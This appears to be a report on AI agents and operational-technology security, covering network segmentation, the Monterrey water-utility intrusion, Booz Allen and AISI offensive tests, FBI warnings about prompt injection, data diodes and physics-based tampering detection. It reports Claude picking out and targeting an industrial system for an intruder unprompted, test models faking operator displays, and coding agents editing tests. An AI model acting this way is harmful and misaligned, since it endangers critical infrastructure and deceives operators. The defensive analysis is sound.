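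The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that the ability to keep operating through an attack should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. It published the paper in November after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

Staff also have to know when to switch to manual operation. The July lockouts made the need obvious, but a controller that is missing its limits and still displays believable readings gives staff no sign that they should switch. Regular manual drills could also help with this, because a worker who reads the tank's gauge can compare it with the level on the control-room screen.

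## AI agents at the boundary between office and plant networks

A utility that takes its controllers off the open internet closes the route that the July intruders used. An intruder then usually has to start in the office network and find a way across to the plant. In January 2026, an AI model helped a human intruder look for such a route at a Mexican water utility, but the attempt failed. Laboratory tests later that year went much further, and they suggest that several common defences had worked partly because human intruders were slow or knew little about industrial equipment.

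### Zones and the links between them

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and restricting the traffic between them. An undivided network with 200 office computers and 40 controllers has 200 × 40 = 8,000 possible connections between the two groups. An intruder who takes over any office computer can try to reach every controller.

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial security, calls the parts zones and the links between them conduits. The owner groups equipment by how serious the consequences would be if an intruder controlled it, then lists the traffic that each conduit may carry. A firewall blocks everything else. A water utility might arrange its zones like this:

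| Zone | Worst result if an intruder controls it | Permitted links |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Stolen records, unpaid bills | Internet, buffer zone |
| Buffer zone | No remote access, out-of-date reports | Office, control room |
| Control room | False displays, harmful commands | Buffer zone, pumps, chemical dosing |
| Pumps and tanks | Flooding, lost pressure | Control room |
| Chemical dosing | Unsafe water | Control room |
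| Safety shutdown | No automatic protection | None outside its own sensors and valves |

An intruder in the office network has to cross three conduits to reach a pump. If each conduit independently stopped nine intruders in ten, one in a thousand would reach the pump, but if the same stolen password opened all three, one in ten would. As with the refinery's layers of protection, the failure rates can be multiplied only if the barriers fail independently.

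The buffer zone contains the brokered gateway for remote access. The gateway opens its own connection to the plant, so a contractor's laptop never exchanges traffic directly with a controller.

Many owners base their zones on the Purdue model, which ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process, from sensors and valves at the bottom to office systems at the top. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* describes the model as still widely accepted. Owners can also divide a single level into smaller zones. In *Build a Holistic OT Cybersecurity Strategy in 4 Steps*, the American consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen describes isolating each facility and controller in a simulated water treatment plant. An intruder who took over one sewage pumping station through its cellular link could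 not move on to the treatment plant.

IEC 62443 grades protection by the kind of intruder it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate intruders with simple means and general skills. Levels 3 and 4 assume intruders with industrial skills and increasing resources. An owner may have chosen level 2 for a pumping station on the assumption that few intruders understood pumps. That assumption is harder to defend if a general-purpose AI model can supply the knowledge.

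### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder used commercial AI models to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and the municipal water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, mostly AI-written scripts. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and built the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish.

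After getting into the utility's office network in January, the intruder asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running a management system that connected industrial equipment to the office. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, and the intruder had shown no real knowledge of them. Claude recognised what the system was, judged it valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a target.

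After two rounds of automated login attempts failed, the intruder turned to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the plant's controls or gained a view of its operations.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Attack the utility | The person |
| Survey the office network | The person |
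| Single out the industrial system | Claude |
| Rank it as a priority target | Claude |
| Choose a way to try to get in | Claude |
| Let the attempts go ahead | The person, at least by not stopping them |
| Give up and steal data elsewhere | The person |

The person supplied the hostile purpose, and Claude extended it to equipment the person had not asked about. Unlike the coding agents that edited tests, Claude was not trying to escape a limit on its own work. But the case shows that an agent with a broad task can identify industrial equipment as useful unprompted. An agent compiling a legitimate inventory of the same network would probably have recognised the system too. Whether it then tried to log in would depend on its instructions and training, and in Monterrey Claude's training did not stop it from helping an intruder.

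The management system required only one password. That password was not broken, but requiring a second proof of identity would have made the outcome depend less on the password's strength.

Dragos stressed that the AI models made the intruder faster but used only publicly known techniques. Claude identified the industrial system within hours of the intruder's entry and completed in hours programming that would normally take days or weeks. As of its May report, Dragos had not seen AI attack industrial sites independently.

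Dragos concluded that owners who rely only on prevention will become less secure as models improve, and that they also need monitoring inside their plant networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and prevention did work at the edge of the Monterrey plant. The office network better supports its argument, because the intruder was active there and outside researchers uncovered the campaign.

### Booz Allen's industrial laboratory

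In October 2026, Booz Allen reported a test in which AI models crossed the boundary between office and plant networks. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test site, an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a factory. It had hundreds of office and industrial devices arranged in zones, including real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen told the models where the parts of the network began and ended but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment.

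*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports that the models met every objective in all eight scenarios. In the last scenario, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. In another, a model replaced the control room's display and noted that it could send real commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie". Investigators of the 2026 controller attacks were worried by the same combination of harmful command and false display.

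One run took just over 16 minutes from the breach of the outer perimeter to action inside the control zone. The models had to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened, so the test shows that they were able to move equipment, but not that they would have done so on their own initiative.

Segmentation, firewalls and security software on the computers slowed the models or raised warnings, but the models often found another route. A bigger weakness was a SCADA gateway with open, pre-approved connections to 14 industrial devices in both of the factory's production areas, including every controller the model had identified, so anyone who controlled the gateway could reach them all. Sending all traffic through one gateway makes the traffic easier to check, but also makes the gateway far more valuable to an intruder. Separate gateways for the two areas, with connections that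 closed after each job, would have limited the damage.

Two obstacles were on the equipment itself. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. A setting that someone can change only at the machine works like the key switch on a safety controller, and acting faster does not help an intruder get past it.

The laboratory made some things easier for the models than a working plant would. The models relied heavily on default passwords, which a careful owner would have replaced. The traffic signal studies did, however, find default passwords on equipment in use. Mistakes in the laboratory spoiled no product and hurt nobody. A working chemical plant has operators who know how the process normally behaves, and usually relief valves or other mechanical protection. Reaching a controller is an important step towards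 damaging such a plant, but the operators and mechanical protection could still prevent the damage.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells security services for industrial systems, and it designed the network and objectives used in the test. Alongside an earlier report on AI attacks, it launched a product that lures attacking agents towards decoys, according to ExecutiveBiz, and called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to prove they are ready for such attacks, which would bring it customers. This is a reason to want a test from an organization without a commercial interest in the result.

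### The UK's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small office network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial site, and Zero Energy simulates a corporate network with no plant.

| Range | Month in 2026 | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
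|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April attempts at Cooling Tower failed in an unexpected place. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model got stuck in the office parts of the simulation and not on the industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. A newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to solve it, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability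 advancing?*

Both early ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security controls and its designers planted no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Three conditions favoured the model: the institute had switched off its safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

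The May result for Cooling Tower probably understates what the December models could do. Office networks were the obstacle in April, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved a much better defended one in every attempt. However, neither range tests models against a plant whose staff are trying to stop the intruder.

A success rate of 3 in 10 is also more worrying than it looks if an agent can try again. If attempts are independent and nobody intervenes, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

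$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^n$$

which is 83 per cent for five attempts. An owner who notices the first failure and cuts off the agent's access keeps the chance at 30 per cent. Monitoring can therefore prevent harm without catching the attempt that would have succeeded, provided that somebody or something acts on the warning.

In response to the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

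### The FBI's December notice

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that intruders were using AI agents to automate several stages of their attacks, from surveying a network to stealing its data. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), uses "super intelligence" (SI), the term US agencies had adopted for AI in official documents. The FBI reported that the campaigns had begun by October and targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. Some of the intruders used ARTEX, a framework for testing a network's defences automatically.

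The activity the FBI describes is on the office side of the boundary and mostly involves login pages, cloud services and web applications. It is evidence that automated intruders are getting into the networks next to industrial equipment, but not that they have taken control of a plant. The agents decide quickly, adjust failed requests at once and immediately use any passwords they find. They also combine several minor faults to gain full control. The FBI therefore advises owners to start with the faults on a path to critical systems instead of following a general severity ranking.

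Its most significant advice is that systems should cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected computers automatically, with security staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Booz Allen's own *Reimagining cyber for a faster fight* illustrates why. A conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a commander's approval, while the automated attacker took six minutes to gain full control of the simulated network's accounts. In the industrial laboratory, approval after 45 minutes would have come 29 minutes after the model reached the control zone, even if the alert had sounded the moment the model broke in.

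Automatic containment is harder to justify in a plant, because isolating the wrong device can stop production or make the process less safe. Suppose a disconnection costs *c*, an intrusion would cost *L*, and disconnecting always prevents the loss. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is genuine, disconnecting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose that ignoring a genuine alarm would lead to a loss of $1 million (the numbers here are invented). Cutting the link between office and plant might cost $5,000 in delayed reports and lost remote access, so it makes sense even if only one alarm in 200 is genuine. Stopping the process might cost $500,000, which makes sense only if at least half the alarms are genuine. An owner can reasonably automate the first action and leave the second to an operator. But the plant must be able to run without the office, or cutting the link will stop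 the process too.

Researchers have also tried to automate responses inside the plant. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an AI agent trained on 14 days of network traffic. It uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process. Packet counts may reveal an intruder, but they do not show whether a tank is nearly full or a reaction is at a delicate stage. The agent is also an enforcement device that can halt production, so an intruder could cause a shutdown by imitating the traffic it treats as hostile, much as one could use a traffic signal's conflict monitor to set a junction's lights flashing.

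### Defences that assume a slow or unskilled intruder

The table applies this evidence to the main measures at the boundary.

| Measure | Relies on a slow intruder | Relies on an unskilled intruder | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment that few people understand | No | Yes | Models can supply the knowledge |
| Human approval before disconnecting anything | Yes | No | Approval may come too late |
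| Yearly test by human specialists | Yes | Partly | Results go out of date |
| Gateway that opens only for scheduled work | Partly | No | An intruder may act while it is open |
| Automatic disconnection | Partly | Partly | Has to recognise the intrusion first |
| Firewall rules between zones | No | Partly | Mistakes in the rules, flaws in the firewall |
| Strong password and a second proof of identity | No | No | Connections left open after login |
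| Key switch or local setting on the machine | No | No | Somebody may leave it in the wrong position |
| No connection between office and plant | No | No | The office loses its data |

Attackers' unfamiliarity with industrial equipment has lost the most value as a defense. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) notes that for years, attacking this equipment required expertise and effort that often discouraged hackers. In Monterrey, Claude supplied the expertise, and Booz Allen's models worked out the layout of an unfamiliar factory without any engineering documents. Owners who have left old equipment poorly protected because nobody would know what to do with it should no longer count on that.

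Yearly tests can also fall behind what models can do. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold between yearly tests, and two later models were well above the trend. The FBI recommends automated testing to find these routes before an intruder does. At a plant, these tests should run on a copy of the control network, because old controllers can fail when a program probes them.

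Scheduled access still gives an intruder less time to act, but a two-hour maintenance job is more than seven times as long as Booz Allen's 16-minute run. Limiting what a contractor can do during the job matters more than shortening it. For example, the gateway could allow a connection to only one pump controller and close that connection when the contractor logs out.

Replacing default passwords with long random ones is worthwhile even against the most capable models. An agent may find a default password on its first attempt. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹² possibilities, or about 3.2 × 10²¹. At a million guesses a second, an agent would need about 50 million years to try half of them, and longer if the controller limited failed logins. A new password does not, however, stop an agent from using a connection that someone has already opened.

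Firewall rules offer more mixed protection. If no permitted route leads from the office to a controller, an intruder gains nothing by retrying a blocked connection faster. But an agent can search thousands of rules for one that an engineer forgot to remove, which a human intruder might not have the patience to find. Short lists of permitted traffic help because an owner can check them completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. A one-way link is stronger still because it removes the return path.

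The boundary offers little protection against an agent that the owner has already let through. The FBI warns that intruders can hide instructions in an email or invoice to trick a company's own AI tools into unauthorised actions. It advises owners to build any system that reads untrusted material so that it cannot change settings without a person's approval. Containment can still be automated, as the FBI also advises, because a mistaken disconnection from the office network is usually easy to reverse, whereas a new pressure limit may do damage before anyone reviews it. The FBI recommends giving software short-lived credentials for specific tasks, so that an agent assigned to read pump data cannot change the pumps or keep its access after the task ends.

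## One-way data links at nuclear plants and for AI advisers

An agent that only reads pump data does not need a connection that can carry commands. A read-only account sets this limit in software, where anyone who takes over the system that manages accounts can change it. A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, sets the same limit in hardware. It has a transmitter on the plant side and a receiver outside, with no physical path back. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls for one-way links around a reactor's most important equipment, and in December 2025 nine government agencies recommended a similar arrangement for AI in industrial plants.

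### How a one-way gateway works

In a common design, the transmitter is a light source at one end of an optical fibre and the receiver is a light sensor at the other. The sensor cannot emit light and the source cannot detect it, so an outside computer cannot send anything to the plant over the fibre. GCSB's *Diodes*, part of New Zealand's government security manual, notes that any incoming data needs a separate path.

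Most network connections need traffic in both directions, because the receiver confirms what has arrived and requests anything missing. SecurityWeek's *Data Diodes*, a sceptical column by a security-industry author, describes how manufacturers make one-way links work with such connections. A computer inside the plant accepts an ordinary connection, splits the data into pieces that need no reply and sends them over the link. A second computer outside reassembles them and opens a new connection to the data's destination.

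The outside computer still can't ask for a lost piece, but the transmitter can send everything twice. If the link loses one piece in 1,000 at random, it loses both copies of only about one piece in a million. A broken fibre loses every copy, so the receiving side has to treat a lack of data as a fault.

A firewall can also be set to let data out and nothing in, but it enforces its rules in software. An engineer can mistype a rule, an intruder with the right password can rewrite one, and a flaw in the firewall may let traffic through despite the rules. The intruders at Petro Rabigh got in through a badly configured firewall. Even the SecurityWeek columnist, who thinks most organisations don't need data diodes, concedes that users cannot misconfigure one.

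The columnist prefers a well-managed firewall that triggers an automatic check whenever someone changes its settings. This is cheaper than a one-way link and allows two-way traffic. But the check starts only after the change, and an automated intruder may need only minutes to exploit it.

A one-way gateway comes close to Anderson's standard for a reference monitor. Nobody can alter it over the network, and an inspector can understand it completely. Anderson also required that the mechanism be impossible to bypass, which a gateway cannot guarantee because any other cable at the site could carry data around it.

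### The worm at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from one database server to the next, infected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. According to OODA Loop (2003), the reactor had been out of service since February 2002, when workers found a 6-by-5-inch hole in its head.

The NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003) gives the fullest account of the infection. The plant's network was linked to the office network of its owner, FirstEnergy. The office network had a firewall whose rules would have blocked the worm, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a connection that bypassed it. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's firm, then spread over that connection to the office network and from there to the plant's network.

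The worm's traffic overloaded the site's network until its computers could no longer communicate. By 4:50 pm the plant had lost its Safety Parameter Display System, which shows operators the most important safety readings. The display was out for 4 hours 50 minutes. The plant process computer failed by 5:13 pm and was out for 6 hours 9 minutes. The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working, and so did the safety display's analogue backup, which had no software for a worm to infect.

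The seriousness of this loss is debatable. The NRC (2003) said in a news release that neither of the lost systems affects the safe operation of a plant. Representative Edward Markey disagreed in a letter to the commission's chairman. Markey (2003) suggested that the display existed because monitoring equipment had failed during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and warned that future worms would not be "polite enough to attack only defueled plants". Markey's argument is stronger. Losing a display does not damage a reactor, but operators need it most when something else has already gone wrong. The analogue backup is a better reason than the NRC's to think that they would have coped.

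NRC regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only communication" with other systems. Davis-Besse therefore allows a rough comparison of the two designs, since the systems covered by that rule kept working while those that relied on the office firewall did not. But Slammer infected only one kind of database server, so the reactor's protective equipment might have escaped it anyway.

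A one-way gateway in place of the office firewall would not have helped, because the consultant's line bypassed that firewall. A one-way gateway between the office and the plant would have kept the worm out of the plant, provided the plant had no other connections. FirstEnergy installed a firewall between the two after the infection.

A patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier could also have stopped the worm, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. Acting on the NRC's February 2002 warning to plants about connections that bypass their defences could have stopped it too, but FirstEnergy's IT staff handled the warning and did not tell the plant's engineers. Hardware that blocks incoming traffic would have worked even if the engineers knew about neither.

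CBS News reported that the commission's advice after the incident was not mandatory. Markey said the NRC had found that FirstEnergy broke no requirement, which he took as a sign that the requirements were inadequate.

### Security levels in Regulatory Guide 5.71

Binding rules took six more years. A timeline from Sandia National Laboratories dates the NRC's cybersecurity regulation to March 2009 and Regulatory Guide 5.71 to January 2010. The guide describes ways to comply that the NRC accepts, and a plant may propose others. The current version of the guide is the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), issued in February of that year. A proposed second revision is among the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), released in June.

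The NRC's 2022 draft of the current version describes an acceptable design with five levels, arranged like the rings of physical security around a reactor.

| Level | Comparable physical area | Traffic with the next level down |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vital area | Outward only |
| 3 | Protected area | Outward only |
| 2 | Rest of the owner's controlled site | Filtered by a device that enforces the site's rules |
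| 1 | Company offices | Filtered in the same way |
| 0 | Public area | None below |

Safety and security equipment belongs at Level 4, along with any supporting equipment that could disable it. Readings can travel from Level 4 to the company's offices, but an intruder in the offices would have to get past two one-way boundaries to send anything back. If a connection may start from a lower level, the plant should refuse everything by default and justify each exception with a risk analysis.

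The draft prefers links that are one-way because of their hardware, but does not require them. This had worried the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety, whose chairman wrote to the commission in 2021 about one-way communication "not implemented in software". A one-way rule in software is in effect a firewall with a very short list of rules, which someone can still edit. Gavrilas (2023) explains in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* that the staff stopped short of banning software links and instead added references to a separate guide on computers in safety systems, so that designers of new reactors would consider such protections early.

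The draft also states that a data diode alone is not adequate protection. An intruder can get around it through a supplier, a portable drive, a wireless connection or physical access to the equipment. The plant should therefore inspect each critical device in person and trace each of its cables to the far end, looking for connections missing from the drawings. A similar check of FirstEnergy's office network should have found the consultant's line. From 2017, NRC inspectors checked that plants had fully implemented their cybersecurity programmes.

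### AI that can read but not write

The same design suits an AI system that advises on how to run a plant. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, separates the equipment that operates a plant from the equipment that monitors and diagnoses it, and connects the two by one-way or analogue links. An AI adviser would be on the monitoring side. It could compare a pump's vibration with years of records and recommend a repair, but it could not send commands to stop the pump or raise its pressure limit.

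CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. They prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network, so that the AI has no standing connection into it. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer through a buffer that the owner audits. They also accept brokered connections, which are two-way, so their advice is looser than the nuclear guide's.

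The agencies advise more caution with an AI system that controls equipment directly than with one that only recommends actions. Recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedure for approving changes, but under direct control a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The agencies advise owners to limit such control unless a person is involved, and to build in points where a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. They judge that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because they can produce plausible but false answers.

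Every process that uses AI also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. This is easy for an adviser behind a one-way link, since the owner can switch it off without stopping the plant. It is harder where AI has been running the process for years. The agencies warn that staff may lose the skill to operate equipment by hand, and few industrial sites are confident that their staff have that skill even now.

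The guidance is voluntary, and some products make it harder to follow. The agencies note that certain industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They tell owners to ask whether a device can run on site without a connection, and to secure the right to turn off its AI features.

The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) is a June draft revision of a guide written with new types of reactor in mind. It covers network designs that support AI, autonomous operation or remote operation. The plant's owner would have to analyse possible attacks, first on the plant's functions and then on individual systems, and confirm that the design is sufficient. The draft suggests data diodes as one way to keep a critical network from extending beyond its physical boundary. It does not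 forbid AI control or require a one-way link.

### Bad advice, portable drives and suppliers

A one-way link blocks commands from the AI, but an operator who follows its advice can make the same change. In the diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use, there is still a chain of arrows from the agent's decision to the plant, and it runs through the operator. Suppose an adviser makes N recommendations a year, a share b of them would do harm, and operators reject a share c of the harmful ones. The number of harmful changes that operators carry out each year is

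$$N \times b \times (1 - c)$$

The one-way link does not affect how many harmful recommendations the AI adviser makes or how many of them operators reject. If the adviser makes 200 recommendations a year, 2 per cent of them are harmful, and operators reject nine in ten of the harmful ones, the plant makes 0.4 harmful changes a year on average. If a long run of good advice makes operators less careful and they reject only half, the average rises to 2.

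The agencies' advice on training is directly relevant to c. They want staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can hear and feel at the machine. An owner could also require a second engineer to approve any recommendation that would loosen a safety limit. An adviser scored on production has an incentive to make such recommendations, and they should be rare enough that the extra review adds little work.

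Software updates are a more practical difficulty. Every computer behind the link will eventually need one, and the SecurityWeek columnist reports that diode manufacturers suggested carrying updates in by hand or using a dial-up line. The dial-up line would be another connection like the consultant's at Davis-Besse. Portable drives can carry malware, and the columnist cites Stuxnet, which is thought to have entered an Iranian nuclear site on USB sticks.

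In its 2022 draft, the NRC asks plants to check that an update contains no known malware and has not been altered in transit. Neither check would catch previously unknown malicious code that a supplier's compromised system had added before the update shipped. Maintenance laptops raise the same problem, because engineers connect them directly to controllers on the protected side. Under the draft, a plant can treat such a laptop as either critical equipment or a portable device, with security controls in both cases.

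Carrying updates by hand also delays them. FirstEnergy went six months without installing a patch that its network could have received in minutes, and a plant behind a one-way link may wait longer. The delay is less dangerous there because a worm that spreads over networks cannot reach the unpatched computers from outside, though malware on a portable drive still can.

Where the AI sits matters because developers update models often. An adviser outside the link can receive a new version without anything entering the plant, whereas every new version of a model built into a controller has to cross the boundary.

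A link that only lets data out doesn't stop sensitive information from leaving, so its owner still needs to monitor outgoing data. Data on how a plant runs can help someone plan a more damaging attack, and the December guidance warns against collecting it in one place without protection. The New Zealand manual recommends monitoring how much data crosses a diode, since a sudden change from the usual volume may indicate malicious activity.

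### When a process needs two-way control

Operators reasonably argue that some work cannot be done across a one-way link. A specialist cannot repair a controller remotely, so someone has to travel to the site, and an unstaffed pumping station may be hours away. In its June draft, the NRC accepts that remote access or control "may be necessary" for some tasks. Operators also cannot individually approve every decision by an AI system that adjusts a pump every 10 seconds, because it makes 8,640 decisions a day.

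The best reply is to divide the plant by function. The June draft advises moving any function that does not need the strictest protection out of the most critical zones. A company can then allow two-way control of ordinary equipment while keeping the shutdown system behind a one-way link. The table lists the choices for an AI system.

| Arrangement | What the AI can change | What limits a bad decision | Possible across a one-way link? |
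|---|---|---|---|
| Reads exported data and advises | Nothing directly | The operator's judgement | Yes |
| Sends a new setting for approval on the control screen | One setting, after approval | The operator's judgement | No |
| Adjusts settings within a fixed range | Settings inside the range | The range and a separate shutdown system | No |
| Adjusts settings and limits | Everything | Mechanical protection, if there is any | No |

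The third arrangement makes the most sense for the pump that needs adjusting every 10 seconds, because people approve the range once instead of thousands of individual settings. If the vessel normally runs at 10 bar and its shutdown system acts at 14 bar, the AI might be allowed to choose any pressure from 9 to 11 bar. It could receive the shutdown system's readings over a one-way link and use them in its planning, but it could not change the 14-bar limit.

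The AI must also be unable to change the range. At an American site in 2026, intruders overrode the safe operating limits in a controller's program. A separate device would protect the range if it passed on only settings between 9 and 11 bar and engineers could adjust it only at the cabinet.

Remote repair fits this scheme less well because a technician may need to change the program. The June draft would allow remote access only if the owner shows that it gives an attacker no usable network path at any stage of an attack that could cause a serious accident or let intruders into the site. That test is hard to pass for a reactor's protective systems, so sending a technician will often be easier. At a pumping station where the worst outcome is a flooded field, a brokered connection that staff open for each job may be a reasonable risk.

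## Detecting tampering from the physics of a water plant

An owner who lets commands into a plant needs to notice when a command or a reading is false, and one way is to check the readings against physics. If water is flowing into a tank and none is leaving, the level has to rise, so a flat level reading means the sensor, the valve or the pump isn't doing what it reports. Much of the research on this monitoring uses a small water treatment plant in Singapore. The method can catch crude tampering within seconds, but its value depends on which sensors an intruder can alter and on what happens after the alarm.

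### The Singapore testbed

The plant, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), belongs to iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It was commissioned on 18 March 2015, according to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the plant covers about 90 square metres and had support from Singapore's Ministry of Defence.

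SWaT purifies 5 gallons (about 19 litres) of water a minute in six stages. Water passes from a storage tank through chemical dosing, fine filters and an ultraviolet unit that destroys leftover chlorine. A pump then forces it through a membrane that removes dissolved impurities, and the last stage stores the clean water. Each stage has a main PLC and a backup.

*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, by Goh, Adepu and colleagues from the testbed's own team, describes the testbed's best-known recording. The recording covers 11 days, seven of normal running and four of staged attacks. It contains network traffic, readings taken every second from 51 sensors and actuators, and labels that mark the attacks. iTrust counts 41 attacks, while several papers that use the data count 36. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*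 (2017) gives two examples of the attacks, one that kept a valve from opening and one that made a tank's level read lower than it was.

Researchers use SWaT because the owners of real plants are reluctant to share their data and cannot let anyone attack a working water supply. A simulation allows any attack, but its false alarms may not resemble those of real equipment. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) rates a testbed as partly suitable for measuring both attacks and false alarms. The team simulated some pump experiments because running them on the testbed would have damaged the equipment. A week of normal running also cannot include a change of season or a burst main, which alter the readings at a real utility without any tampering.

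### Predicting the next reading

For a water tank, the prediction follows from the fact that water doesn't appear or vanish. If h is the level, A the area of the tank's base, and the two Q terms the volumes that flow in and out each second, then

$$h(t+1) = h(t) + \frac{Q_{\text{in}}(t) - Q_{\text{out}}(t)}{A}$$

In an invented example, a tank has a base of 2 square metres, and 5 litres flow in and 2 flow out each second. The level should rise by 1.5 millimetres a second. If the last reading was 600 millimetres, the monitor predicts 601.5 one second later. If the sensor has stuck at 600, the error is 1.5 millimetres.

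One error of that size could be noise, so the monitor adds up the errors over time:

$$S(t+1) = \max\big(0,\ S(t) + |\text{error}| - \text{allowance}\big)$$

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, then resets S to zero. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, each sample from the stuck sensor adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to S.

| Sample | Expected level (mm) | Reading (mm) | Error | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
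| 1 | 601.5 | 600 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 601.5 | 600 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 601.5 | 600 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 601.5 | 600 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 601.5 | 600 | 1.5 | 5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after five seconds, when the water has risen by 7.5 millimetres. The allowance offsets ordinary noise, so S stays close to zero while the plant runs normally. Without the floor at zero, S would become strongly negative over a quiet week, and a real fault would have to cancel that before the alarm sounded.

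Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed judged each reading separately instead of keeping a running total. For the same number of false alarms, the running total limited an intruder more effectively on the testbed, in data from a large American water utility and in simulation. Small deviations can still pass either kind of test.

At SWaT, the water's acidity is harder to predict than a tank's level because it responds to the dosing pump only after a delay, and not in proportion. Urbina and colleagues therefore had to estimate its behaviour from recorded data. Many newer detectors learn the whole plant's behaviour from the seven normal days and flag any departure from it. iTrust's own detector, which SUTD describes as patented, instead applies rules of physics to readings from across the testbed.

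A learned detector may treat tampering as normal if someone was tampering with the plant while the training data was recorded. A conservation law does not have this weakness. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven detectors on SWaT data contaminated in this way. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) proposes checking data against physics before a detector learns from it, and notes that nobody had studied such a check on SWaT or two similar testbeds. The problem would be worse with an AI agent that had been adjusting a plant for months, because its adjustments would be part of the record of normal operation.

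### What false alarms cost

A monitor that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If each check has a 0.01 per cent chance of a false alarm, the daily number is

$$86{,}400 \times 0.0001 = 8.64$$

or about nine. If each of SWaT's 51 signals had its own check with the same error rate, there would be about 440. Staff who investigate nine false alarms every day may soon stop looking, and the alarm then protects the plant no better than the unwatched door alarms on traffic signal cabinets.

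Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to state the average time between false alarms. An engineer can judge whether one false alarm an hour is acceptable, but can't judge a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent without knowing how often the monitor checks.

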